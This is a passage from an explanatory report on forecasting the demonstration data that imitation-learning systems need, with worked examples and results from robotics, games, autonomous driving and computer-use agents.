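The researchers also pretrained on four different amounts of data, and when they fine-tuned on 15% of the task data, each increase in pretraining data raised the score. They concluded that a team with plenty of task data might need less pretraining, which fits the falling multiplier in the Python experiments.

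Pretraining did not help on every task. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 33.5% of attempts, well below the model trained from scratch, and in 89 of 200 attempts the robot never left its starting position. The team also warned that many robotics papers may be measuring noise because they run too few trials. Their own uncertainty intervals do not include variation between training runs.

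In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of human data, pretraining models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video. They used software to estimate how the wearer's hands moved. They then fine-tuned each model on the same robot demonstrations of five tasks, such as sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe, with 100 demonstrations per task except rolling up a shirt, which had 20. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished attempts, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

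The error in predicting hand movements in unseen human video fell along an almost perfectly regular curve:

error = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error beyond about 3,000 hours. The formula works if D is in thousands of hours, with the error falling from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested. Even then, the predicted error reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so the formula must stop holding somewhere before that.

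The robot scores can't keep rising linearly with the logarithm of hours either. That trend would reach a perfect score at about 170,000 hours. GEN-0 was pretrained on 270,000 hours of data and was far from perfect, although it used different robots and tasks. Zheng and colleagues sensibly do not extrapolate beyond the hours they measured.

They also report learning new tasks from one robot demonstration, with scores of 0.88 for folding a shirt and 0.55 for unscrewing bottle caps. But the model also trained on 100 human demonstrations for the shirt and 100 for each bottle, recorded with matching cameras. It had first trained on about 50 hours of human and 4 hours of robot recordings from 344 other tabletop tasks, and models without this extra stage failed. Human demonstrations had largely replaced robot ones, and they are cheaper but still take time to record.

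### GEN-0 and a law for prediction error

Generalist was the first of these groups to offer a formula as a planning tool. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes models pretrained on recordings from homes, warehouses and other workplaces. The company took versions pretrained on different amounts of this data and fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego and packing fast food. It then measured how far their predicted actions were from the recorded ones on data the models had not seen. More pretraining lowered the error on all 16 sets, and the error followed

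L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where L is the prediction error after fine-tuning, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants for each task set. D counts action trajectories (recorded sequences of movement) instead of hours. The amount of fine-tuning data stays fixed.

This is the power law without a floor, and solving it for the data gives

D = D_c·L^(−1/α)

Reducing the error by a tenth would take 2.9 times as much pretraining data if α were 0.1, and about eight times as much if α were 0.05.

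Generalist used the curve for clothes handling, which includes sorting, buttoning and hanging, to predict the error with a billion trajectories. It says such estimates guide its conversations with partners and can show how much more data a given level of performance needs.

Customers should treat these estimates cautiously because the law describes how much pretraining data Generalist has to collect, while a customer wants to know how many demonstrations to record. Generalist says its laws can predict this too, but the published formula holds the fine-tuning data fixed. Predicting the number of demonstrations would require a separate curve for each amount of fine-tuning data, or a joint law like the one for language models.

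The missing error floor is a problem too, because two people never button a shirt with identical movements, so no model can predict every recorded action exactly. Counting trajectories also treats them all as equally useful, but Generalist found that the quality and diversity of pretraining data mattered more than its volume.

The most serious limit of a law for prediction error is that it does not predict success rate. The customer wants a robot that packs the phone, and the same fall in error might raise success from 5% to 10% on one task and from 50% to 90% on another. In the EgoScale experiments, the robots' scores rose from 0.30 to 0.71 as error fell by a little over a third, but that relationship came from five models on one set of tasks. The section on games and driving discusses why the two measures can diverge.

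Generalist measured success on real robots in blind comparisons, but did not fit its formula to these success rates. Among models trained on 5.6 hours of task data, success rose with the amount of pretraining. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, came from models that combined all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data.

### Why the small models stopped improving

The law applies only to models that are large enough. Generalist's models with 1 billion weights soon stopped improving with more pretraining, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company compares this to *ossification*, a term from the Python experiments, where the smallest pretrained models, with about a million weights, ended up worse than from-scratch models when both were trained on very large amounts of Python.

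The usual explanation, which is plausible but which neither team tested directly, is that a small model's weights fill up with what it learned early and can't absorb much more. Hernandez and colleagues thought pretraining might have left their small models with bad starting weights, which better settings might have overcome. Generalist suggests that physical skills need larger models than language does, since ossification in language models had appeared at a much smaller size.

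A learning curve measured with a 1-billion-weight model could flatten because the model is too small, as with the smaller ball-rolling network.

### GEN-1: an hour of robot data per task

Generalist announced GEN-1 in April 2026, with about half a million hours of pretraining data. All of that data came from people wearing recording devices, so fine-tuning was the model's first experience of controlling a robot. The company compared it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

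| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Packing phones was by far the easiest task without pretraining, but GEN-0 did better at folding boxes. A team therefore could not have predicted GEN-0's success rate on a task by multiplying the from-scratch rate by a standard gain.

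GEN-1 also folded boxes 200 times in a row without anyone stepping in, and packed phones more than 100 times in a row. If Generalist did not choose those runs for being unusually good, the true success rates were, with 95% confidence, above about 98.5% for folding boxes and 97% for packing phones. Generalist says that not every task it tried reached 99%.

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the extra pretraining data. Generalist also changed the training method, let the model learn from its own attempts, added human guidance and altered how the model runs on the robot. The company says it is more accurate to call GEN-1 a system than a model. The table compares two recipes at one amount of task data, so it can't provide a learning curve for either.

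### GEN-1.5: from one demonstration to five minutes

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) tested ten short tasks, such as opening jars, working zippers and taking money out of a wallet. With a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in the model's 30-second memory and no change to its weights, the robot succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. Fine-tuning the model on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, raised success to 83% with only ten weight updates.

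These two results do not lie on the same learning curve because they come from different methods, one of which doesn't train the model at all. A power law without a floor, fitted through both, would have an exponent of 0.225 and reach 99% at about 15 million demonstrations. That number is implausible, since GEN-1 reached 99% on longer tasks with about an hour of data. Ten updates is also a very short training run, and Generalist did not tune the procedure.

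Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, describes results similar to Generalist's from two other start-ups, Rhoda and Skild, and from Ant Group's robotics team. Paxton writes that robot models often need specific training to learn from a demonstration held in memory, whereas Generalist says that GEN-1.5 picked up the ability from ordinary pretraining. Skild reports that its model's success rate follows a scaling law when the model learns from a demonstration in memory. Such a law is closer to what a customer needs than one for prediction error.

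### Which forecasts have met an outcome

In April 2026, Generalist expected the data needed per task to fall as its base models improved. That forecast has held up so far, with GEN-1.5 learning simple tasks from minutes of data four months later. Generalist says it does not yet see where the trend levels off.

Generalist's numerical forecast has not been publicly tested. The announcements of GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 do not compare the predicted error for handling clothes with a measured one. The new models also could not have tested the formula properly, because it assumes that only the amount of pretraining data changes, and the training methods changed as well. Generalist has not published a case in which it told a customer how much data a given success rate would require and then checked the prediction.

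Of the formulas described here, only the joint law for language models was tested directly on held-back results, and its prediction for the largest model was inaccurate. The Toyota and EgoScale results show how much pretraining helped at the sizes the researchers measured. They suggest that more pretraining will lower the data requirement, but they don't establish what the new requirement will be.

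### A requirement that expires with the base model

A data requirement applies only to one base model, and these models now change faster than anyone can record a large dataset. GEN-1 appeared five months after GEN-0, and in some tests it matched GEN-0 with a tenth as much task data.

One clerk would need about eight months to make the 15,000 recordings in the insurance office's estimate. If a better base model came out after five months and cut the requirement to a tenth, or 1,500, the clerk would already have made about 9,400 recordings, when the first month's work would have been enough.

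The office could still fine-tune the new model on the recordings, but its estimate would no longer be useful. It could not safely correct the estimate by dividing by the developer's advertised saving. Under the joint law, savings vary with the task and fine-tuning method, and the cup-turning result shows that a pretrained model can do worse than one trained from scratch.

It is safer to repeat the pilot when a new model appears. The office can fine-tune the model on the same 50, 100 and 200 recordings, test it on the same past claims and fit a new curve. This requires some computing time but no new recordings, provided that the office has kept its pilot data and test claims unchanged. Until then, it makes sense to record in batches of a few weeks instead of committing to the full 15,000.

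## Games and driving: forecasts for long sequences of decisions

A model that plays a game or drives a car makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects what it faces next. Developers usually train such a model on single decisions, so the easiest learning curve to draw shows its error on those, but users care whether it wins the game or finishes the drive. Researchers working on games and cars have compared the two measures on far more data than most robotics teams can collect, and in a few cases they have forecast a data requirement and then checked it.

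### From single steps to whole tasks

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time but can never repair a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, its success rate is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

A policy that must get 20 steps in a row right needs 0.95^(1/20), or 99.74%, accuracy at each step to succeed in 95% of attempts. If error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.3, with no error floor, reducing the error per step from 5% to 0.26% takes about 20,000 times as much data.

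| Error per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Data needed if the exponent is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% | 10 times |
| 1.25% | 78% | 28% | 100 times |
| 0.63% | 88% | 53% | 1,000 times |
| 0.31% | 94% | 73% | 10,000 times |

The error per step falls as steadily for the long task as for the short one. But a team testing the 100-step task at the first row's error rate would need about 170 attempts to see one success, and might conclude that the model had learned nothing. This may explain some of the sudden jumps in robots' success rates.

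Models can often correct their own mistakes. If a model corrects nine out of ten, a 5% error rate per step has the effect of a 0.5% rate, and success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 90%. Open-loop testing gives this model the same score as one that never corrects its mistakes, because neither model continues from its own mistakes during the test.

Open-loop error is also the same for harmless and dangerous deviations of equal size. A car 30 centimetres to the left of the recorded path is fine on an empty road but may hit a cyclist on a busy one.

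The choice of measure can change a forecast even when the pilot is the same. Suppose entering a claim at the insurance office takes 20 steps and no mistake can be repaired. The pilot's success rates of 60% and 70% on whole claims then correspond to error rates of 2.52% and 1.77% per step. A power law without a floor, fitted to the step errors, predicts 95% correct claims at about 8,700 recordings. The same formula fitted to whole claims gave 15,000, although both curves match the pilot exactly.

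### How one mistake leads to others

So far we have assumed that the chance of a mistake stays the same throughout the task. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that it may rise after the first mistake. A mistake can take the model into a situation that the expert never reached. The training data has no examples of what to do there, so the model is more likely to make another mistake and move further from the situations it was trained on. For example, if the expert driver never leaves the lane, the data has no examples of getting back into it.

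Their bound covers the worst case, in which the first mistake ruins every later step. Let T be the number of steps and ε the average chance of a mistake per step in situations the expert reaches. If that chance is the same at every step, a first mistake at step 1 costs T steps, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of ruined steps is then at most

ε·(T + (T−1) + … + 1) = ε·T(T+1)/2

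If all the risk is in the first step instead, the chance of a mistake there is Tε and a mistake loses T steps, so the expected loss is T²ε, which is the general limit.

With a 1% chance of error at each of 20 steps, independent mistakes would average 0.2 per attempt, while the bound is 4. Doubling the number of steps doubles the average but quadruples the bound.

This is a worst case, and many tasks are far from it. In a later paper with Geoffrey Gordon, Ross and Bagnell showed that the total is at most uTε if the expert could recover from any mistake within u extra steps. The value of u is small for a car that drifts slightly on a wide road and large for a robot that drops a glass. Here ε is the error rate in situations the model itself reaches, which open-loop tests do not measure.

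### Asking the expert for corrections

That paper, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), also introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a model on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
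4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on everything, and repeat.

The researchers first tried DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A human player supplied the correct steering, at about 1,000 examples per lap. Adding more of the player's own laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15.

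They also trained a model to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program that could see the game's internal state. Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the program always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never included Mario standing right next to an obstacle. Adding more recordings did not help. With DAgger, the model eventually learned to get unstuck, and Mario travelled about 3,000 units on stages roughly 4,250 long.

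DAgger's gain was much smaller when the model's earlier answers had little effect on its later inputs. In a task of reading handwritten words letter by letter, where the only input that depended on the model was its label for the previous letter, DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

In the racing game, a learning curve fitted to the player's laps would have been flat, and the team would have concluded that no amount of data was enough. In fact, about 15 laps of corrections were enough. The peg-insertion experiment showed the same thing on a real robot with 100 corrections. Developers now train computer-use agents on the agents' own mistakes, as the next section describes.

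### When the length of the task stops mattering

The T² in the bound suggests that long tasks need enormously more demonstrations than short ones. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions they need no more at all. Their guarantee for an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation is

shortfall ≤ 8R·log(2M/δ)/n

The shortfall is how far the model's average reward falls below the expert's, and n is the number of complete demonstrations. R is the largest reward possible in one attempt, M is the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If an attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1 and the shortfall is the expert's success rate minus the model's.

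The number of demonstrations the formula requires does not depend on the length of the task. With a million candidate policies and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, about 2,800 demonstrations are enough to come within five percentage points of the expert's success rate, whether the task has 20 steps or 2,000. This shows that length alone need not make an expert harder to copy. The formula is no use for budgeting, though, because real neural networks have infinitely many possible settings and the constants describe a worst case.

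The improvement over the old bound comes from the loss function. The older analysis counted wrong actions, while Foster and colleagues analysed the logarithmic loss, which most practical systems already use. This loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to each action the expert took. Minimising its sum over a recording makes the whole recording as probable as possible, so a well-trained model rarely disagrees with the expert anywhere in it. Until the first disagreement, the model's attempt and the expert's are identical, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same in the model's attempts as in the expert's recordings. That chance is small, so mistakes cannot build up in most attempts.

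The guarantee needs several conditions:

- The type of model must be capable of copying the expert exactly, which includes seeing what the expert sees.
- The same weights must serve every step, as they do in nearly all practical systems.
- The expert must not vary.

Human experts don't always make the same choice in the same situation. For such experts, the upper bound on the learner's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a consistent expert. If every step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the sequence's length.

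Under the first two conditions, asking the expert for corrections has no general advantage over ordinary recordings. Corrections did help in the racing game, but the guarantee probably does not apply there. The kart's steering was a simple weighted sum of the pixels in a 25 × 19 image, and such a model probably could not copy a human player exactly.

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the gap between the learner and the expert did not grow as attempts got longer. In both, the expert was another program, so the results may not hold for human demonstrators.

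### NetHack: forecasting the data needed to match a program

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that generates new levels each time it is played, and a single game can take many thousands of decisions. The best automatic player in 2023 was AutoAscend, which follows hand-written rules. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) trained networks to copy AutoAscend and tried to forecast how much data the networks would need to play as well as it does.

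They trained networks of 14 sizes, from 10,000 to 500 million weights, on up to about 60 billion recorded decisions. For each amount of computation, they found the network and dataset sizes that gave the lowest loss on held-out games. The lowest loss and the best average score, measured over 1,000 games per model, both followed power laws in computation. The score was also a power law in the loss. They found similar laws on eight Atari games, where the networks reached their experts' scores on all but one.

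This gave them a chain of formulas, which they worked through backwards. They started with AutoAscend's score of about 10,000, then found the loss that should produce it, the computation that should produce that loss, and the best network and dataset for that much computation. The result was a network with 43 million weights and a dataset of 144 billion decisions. A second way of fitting the same training runs gave 17 million weights and 362 billion decisions, 2.5 times as much data.

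Tuyls and colleagues then used earlier fits to plan a larger training run, with a network of 30 million weights and 115 billion decisions. Training took 11 days on eight graphics processors. The network scored at least 1.5 times as high as earlier neural players but did not match AutoAscend. This was an imperfect test of the forecast because the dataset was 20% smaller than the lower estimate and less than a third the size of the higher one. They suggested that small errors in the exponents had grown large over the long extrapolation. Their forecasts for the next size up had been accurate.

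A later version of the study used a newer type of network and forecast performance at 40 and 55 billion decisions. The loss was almost exactly as predicted, and the scores were slightly better than predicted. But the scores levelled off well below AutoAscend's. In one version of the game, the best network scored 7,784, compared with an average of 17,274 in AutoAscend's recordings. Forecasting performance a short way ahead had worked, but no amount of data may have been enough to match AutoAscend.

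Tuyls and colleagues investigated one likely reason for the plateau, that AutoAscend used information the networks lacked. AutoAscend keeps track of earlier events, and the loss kept falling as they let the network look back further, up to 4,096 steps. It also checks its inventory, which earlier neural players could not see, and giving the network the inventory lowered the loss further. If a model lacks information the expert used, more recordings of the same kind may not bring it up to the expert's level. Before recording more, the insurance office could check for this by asking whether its clerks ever look at a paper file or phone a colleague while entering a claim.

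This case is also hard to apply to human demonstrations because the expert was a program, AutoAscend, which could generate 150 billion decisions on request. At one decision per second, a person would need more than 3,600 years without a break to produce the 115 billion used for training. AutoAscend also plays poorly by human standards, scoring about 10,000 against an average of 127,000 for people, so a perfect copy of it would still have been far from human level. Recordings of human games exist, but they don't include the players' actions.

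### Thirty million examples of driving

Driving offers plenty of human demonstrations, because a car can record its driver on every trip. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a model to drive by copying people. They found that "30 million examples are still not enough" for complex situations, even though separate systems interpreted the car's surroundings and carried out the steering.

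The researchers added synthetic perturbations to the recorded driving, so that the training data included situations good drivers avoid, and they penalized undesirable events during training. The resulting model handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car. The method was a form of DAgger without the expert, since the researchers generated the mistakes themselves.

### A tested forecast of driving hours

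*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) provides the best check on a predicted data requirement in driving. Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models on ten nested datasets of human driving, from 16 to 8,192 hours, recorded in more than ten countries. The models used a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation instruction to predict the car's path over the next three seconds. The main measure was the distance between the predicted and actual positions at the end of those three seconds. The test drives came from different areas than the training drives.

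They fitted four formulas to the results from datasets of up to 512 hours and chose the one that best predicted the errors at 1,024 and 2,048 hours. For most kinds of driving, this was the power law with a floor. They then refitted it to all the results up to 2,048 hours and used it to estimate how much data would be needed to reach the errors they had measured at 4,096 and 8,192 hours.

| Kind of driving | Forecast where the true answer was 4,096 hours | Forecast where the true answer was 8,192 hours |
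|---|---|---|
| All driving | 2,593 | 4,793 |
| Keeping in lane | 2,609 | 4,931 |
| Changing lanes | 2,879 | 10,000 |
| Turning | 1,961 | 2,789 |

Seven of the eight forecasts were too low, and the worst was about a third of the true number, even though conditions were favourable. The curve had eight points, and the target was only two to four times the size of the largest dataset in the fit.

The forecasts missed because the learning curve was nearly flat. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error only from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres, so predicting an error about two centimetres too low made the estimated data requirement wrong by 3,400 hours.

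Naumann and colleagues then fitted the formula to all ten datasets and forecast how much more driving would be needed to reduce the error further. Cutting it by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000, or about 31 years of nonstop driving. Based on their published constants, the error floor is only about 6.6% below the error at 8,192 hours, so by this curve no amount of extra driving would cut the error by more than that.

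A larger network matched the small network's 8,192-hour result with only about 3,000 hours, so the floor came partly from the small network rather than from driving itself. The training schedule may also have contributed. The small network went through the 16-hour dataset 20 times but the 8,192-hour dataset only twice, and Cowling's robot experiments show that such a schedule can make a curve flatten early.

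### Better predictions without better driving

Naumann and colleagues also had their models drive a simulated car on two quiet stretches of highway, where the main task was to stay in lane. The average distance the car travelled before leaving the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre, which is about 36 seconds at 100 km/h. Increasing the data 32-fold beyond that made the models' predictions steadily more accurate, but the car didn't drive any further.

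Using a bigger planning network did not remove the plateau, and neither did altering the training images to resemble the simulator's. The researchers attribute the plateau partly to the problem that Ross and Bagnell described, since a car that drifts ends up in positions that are rare in the human driving data. That is plausible, but differences between real and simulated images could also be responsible, and the test covered only two stretches of road.

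In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) used about 4 million short recordings, or 30,000 hours, from the carmaker Li Auto and its research partners. They trained models on six dataset sizes, starting at 10,000 recordings, and trained each model until it stopped improving. The average distance between predicted and actual paths followed a power law with an exponent of 0.188 and no floor. At that rate, halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

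They then tested the models in 100 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. The closed-loop score combined safety, efficiency, obeying traffic rules, comfort and following the route, and it did not follow a power law:

- Scores for efficiency and following the route rose steadily with more data.
- The score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly.
- Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings.

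Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the open-loop and closed-loop tests used different scenes, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a company that forecast its data needs from path error would have planned for steady progress, even though gains in the safety score were already slowing at less than a fifth of the full dataset.

### Adding the right kind of driving

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether choosing what to record would improve performance. They kept the total at 2 million recordings and increased the share of two rare situations that the model handled badly, both involving moves between main roads and side roads.

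| Situation | Recordings of it | Average path error on it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes to reach a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

In the first situation, about 17,000 extra recordings cut the error by a third. If the error there had followed the overall curve, the same improvement would have taken more than eight times the whole dataset, or about 14 million extra recordings. As with rooms for robots, you can't tell from the total count which data the model lacks. But these results are open-loop, so they don't show that the car would handle the situations better on the road.

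Models also handled some situations that were missing from their training data. Zheng and colleagues removed every recording of two situations, one of which was steering around obstacles at high speed. When trained on 50,000 recordings of other driving, the model did worse on the missing situations than on similar ones in its training data. With 2 million, most of the gap disappeared, apparently because the model could combine high-speed driving with steering around obstacles at low speed. Because some rare situations may not need their own recordings, the total requirement is even harder to forecast.

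### Half a million hours at Waymo

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, is the largest of these studies. It used 500,000 hours of driving, about 60 times as much as NVIDIA's largest dataset, to train models that predict how the car and the road users around it will move. Performance improved as a power law in total training compute, and the loss predicted the models' scores on other measures well. Closed-loop results also improved with scale.

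Waymo's result differs from the plateaus in the other two studies. Waymo had far more data, let its models grow with the dataset, and worked on a somewhat different task, so it isn't clear which of these explains the difference. The result at least suggests that a closed-loop plateau at 256 hours or 700,000 recordings need not be permanent.

The law describes what happens when computation grows and the team chooses the best combination of model and data each time, so it does not directly show how many hours of data a developer needs. The best model size grew about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. A developer who collected more driving data but kept the same model would follow a different, flatter curve.

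None of these curves covers the rare failures that matter most on public roads. A company needs about 3 million kilometres without a failure to show, with the same 95% confidence as for the assembly robots, that its car fails less than once per million kilometres. A hundred simulated scenes can rank models but are far too few to measure a rate that low.

Waymo does not rely on scale alone. Waymo (2026) wrote in August that using fewer, larger models lets it benefit from scaling laws, but that a single network turning camera images straight into steering commands risks failures nobody can explain. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI. Waymo competes with companies that rely on such networks, so it has an interest in saying this. But it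 has also driven more than 200 million driverless miles and has more human driving data than either of the other studies used, and it still does not treat the amount of data as deciding when a car is safe enough.

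## Office computer work: forecasting from recorded human tasks

Software on an office computer can record the user's screen, mouse movements and keystrokes. A developer can train a model on these recordings to choose the next click or keystroke from what is on the screen. Unlike a robot, the model acts through the same mouse and keyboard as the person it copies. That person may be the worker whose job the model is meant to do.

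### Logging employees at Meta

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would record its staff's computer use. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, describes software that logged US employees' clicks, keystrokes and mouse movements in certain work apps and websites, and took occasional screenshots for context. Meta wanted the data because its models were good at coding but still struggled with basic computer skills, such as choosing from a dropdown menu.

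According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against Meta's logging programme. They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that it would help Meta replace them. In June Meta let employees pause the logging for up to 30 minutes. It later suspended the programme after an engineer found that the data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings, so there is no published learning curve from the programme.

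A log of someone's working day also needs a lot of preparation before a model can learn tasks from it, because it doesn't show where one task ends and the next begins, or what the person was trying to do.

### How OpenCUA made its recordings

In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by asking people to record one task at a time and write down its goal. They published 22,625 recordings from Windows, Mac and Ubuntu Linux computers, averaging 18.6 steps. The demonstrators chose what to do from a list of about 200 applications and websites. The team asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five.

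The demonstrators recorded about ten tasks an hour. The whole collection took six months and cost about $32,000, or $1.40 per recording, including the written reasoning described below.

A single task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard signals, so the researchers merged them into larger actions, such as "click here" or "type this text". They then paired each action with the screen as it was just before. For a click, they used the screen from before the mouse started moving, because otherwise the pointer would already have been over the right button and the model could have learned to click wherever the pointer was.

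A model trained directly on about 27,000 recordings completed only 4.4% of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, which tests models on a real Ubuntu desktop with tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. A program checks whether the model finished each task correctly.

The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, write out the reasoning behind every recorded step, including what had just changed on the screen, whether the last step was a mistake and what to do next. They kept recordings that contained human errors, using the notes on the wrong actions to teach the model to notice and correct mistakes, but not training it to copy the actions themselves. Training on 27,000 recordings with this reasoning added gave a score of 18.5%, more than four times the earlier one.

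### Results as the data grew

Wang and colleagues trained one base model, the seven-billion-weight Qwen2-VL, on different amounts of data. With 7,000 Ubuntu recordings, it completed 9.8% of OSWorld tasks. With 27,000 recordings, 10,000 from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and Mac computers, it completed 18.5%. The Windows and Mac recordings helped even though OSWorld runs on Ubuntu.

Increasing the Ubuntu recordings alone from 3,000 to 10,000 raised scores by an average of 72% across three tests, and increasing the Windows and Mac recordings alone from 3,000 to 14,000 raised them by an average of 125%. These are relative gains, so a 72% gain would take a score of 10% to 17.2%.

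### Forecasting the human level

People completed 72.36% of OSWorld tasks. A team that had only the OpenCUA results could have tried to forecast how many recordings a model would need to match them. The simplest assumption is that the success rate grows as a power of the number of recordings:

success rate = a·n^b

A 72% gain from 3.3 times the data gives an exponent of b = 0.45, and a 125% gain from 4.7 times the data gives b = 0.53. From a starting point of 18.5% with 27,000 recordings, reaching the human level would take about 560,000 recordings with the first exponent and 360,000 with the second. That many recordings would cost between $500,000 and $800,000 at OpenCUA's prices and take eight to twelve years to make at its pace.

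The two estimates are close, but both assume the success rate keeps growing in a way that would take it past 100% at around a million recordings. The table gives the predictions of other formulas that pass exactly through the two OSWorld scores, 9.8% and 18.5%.

| Assumption | Recordings needed for 72.36% |
|---|---|
| The success rate grows as a power of n | 490,000 |
| The odds of success grow as a power of n | 2.4 million |
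| Each doubling of n adds the same number of points | 115 million |
| The failure rate falls as a power of n, with no floor | 48 billion |

The last row uses the same power law as the insurance office's forecast. It gives an absurdly large data requirement because the failure rate fell only from 90.2% to 81.5%, which implies an exponent of 0.075.

The estimate in the first row is uncertain even if the formula is right. With 369 test tasks, the two scores have standard errors of about 1.5 and 2 points. If each score were off by that much in opposite directions, the estimate could be as low as 175,000 recordings or as high as 6 million.

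### How models passed the human level

Larger base models raised the score much faster than the curve suggested. Wang and colleagues trained models with 7, 32 and 72 billion weights, which completed 26.6%, 34.8% and 45.0% of tasks. The first two used about 40,000 recordings. The largest used more than that, plus 8,000 recordings of another AI system at work, so its size doesn't account for the whole gain. On the small model's curve, reaching 45% would have taken about 180,000 recordings.

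These three scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a newer version of the test. Its makers, XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, fixed more than 300 problems in the old version. The fixes probably explain little of the improvement, because the small model scored 18.5% on the old version and 19.9% on the new one. But the human score comes from the old version, so it's only roughly comparable with results on the new one.

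Repeated attempts also raised scores without new data. Wang and colleagues ran their small model 16 times on every task. Single attempts succeeded 18.4% of the time, while at least one of the 16 attempts succeeded on 39.2% of tasks. On the naive curve, an improvement that large would take about five times as many recordings. The model often failed for small reasons, such as forgetting to click "Save".

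A system can benefit from extra attempts only if it can recognise which one succeeded. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, had one model summarise what each attempt did and another pick the best. With GPT-5, their agent completed 62.6% of OSWorld tasks in single attempts and 69.9% when it picked the best of ten. Taking five attempts from GPT-5 and five from Claude Opus 4.5 raised this to 72.6%, just above the human score.

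OSWorld makes it easy to attempt a task several times and choose the best result, because each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the computer. An insurance office can't submit the same claim ten times and choose the best submission, although it could do something similar if the insurer provided a test copy of its portal.

By August 2026, AI systems could comfortably beat the human score in a single attempt. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results, in which Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of tasks without writing code to control the computer, and the best system of any kind completed 90.2%. If a company had started OpenCUA-style recording in 2025 to reach the human level, other developers would have passed that level before the company had collected a tenth of the recordings it forecast it would need.

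It isn't possible to say how many human recordings these results took. Wang and colleagues describe the training data of the most capable commercial systems as closed and proprietary, and they published OpenCUA mainly to give researchers an open alternative. Training methods have advanced enough for a smaller model to match a much larger one. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a list of published scores, has EvoCUA-8B at 46.1%, about the same as the 72-billion-parameter OpenCUA model. EvoCUA's developers generate tasks and recordings automatically and use them to keep updating the model.

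The test has also become too easy to show what models still can't do. XLANG Lab has released a harder successor with 108 tasks. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. In early September 2026, the highest score on Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) was 46.7%, for GPT-5.5. That score includes credit for partly finished tasks, so GPT-5.5 must have fully completed a smaller share. The official results were more than two months old by then, so newer models may do better.

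Recording people doing such long tasks would cost far more than recording for OpenCUA did. A demonstrator who records ten short tasks in an hour would need about 16 times as long for each task of this length.

### Training on the model's own wrong turns

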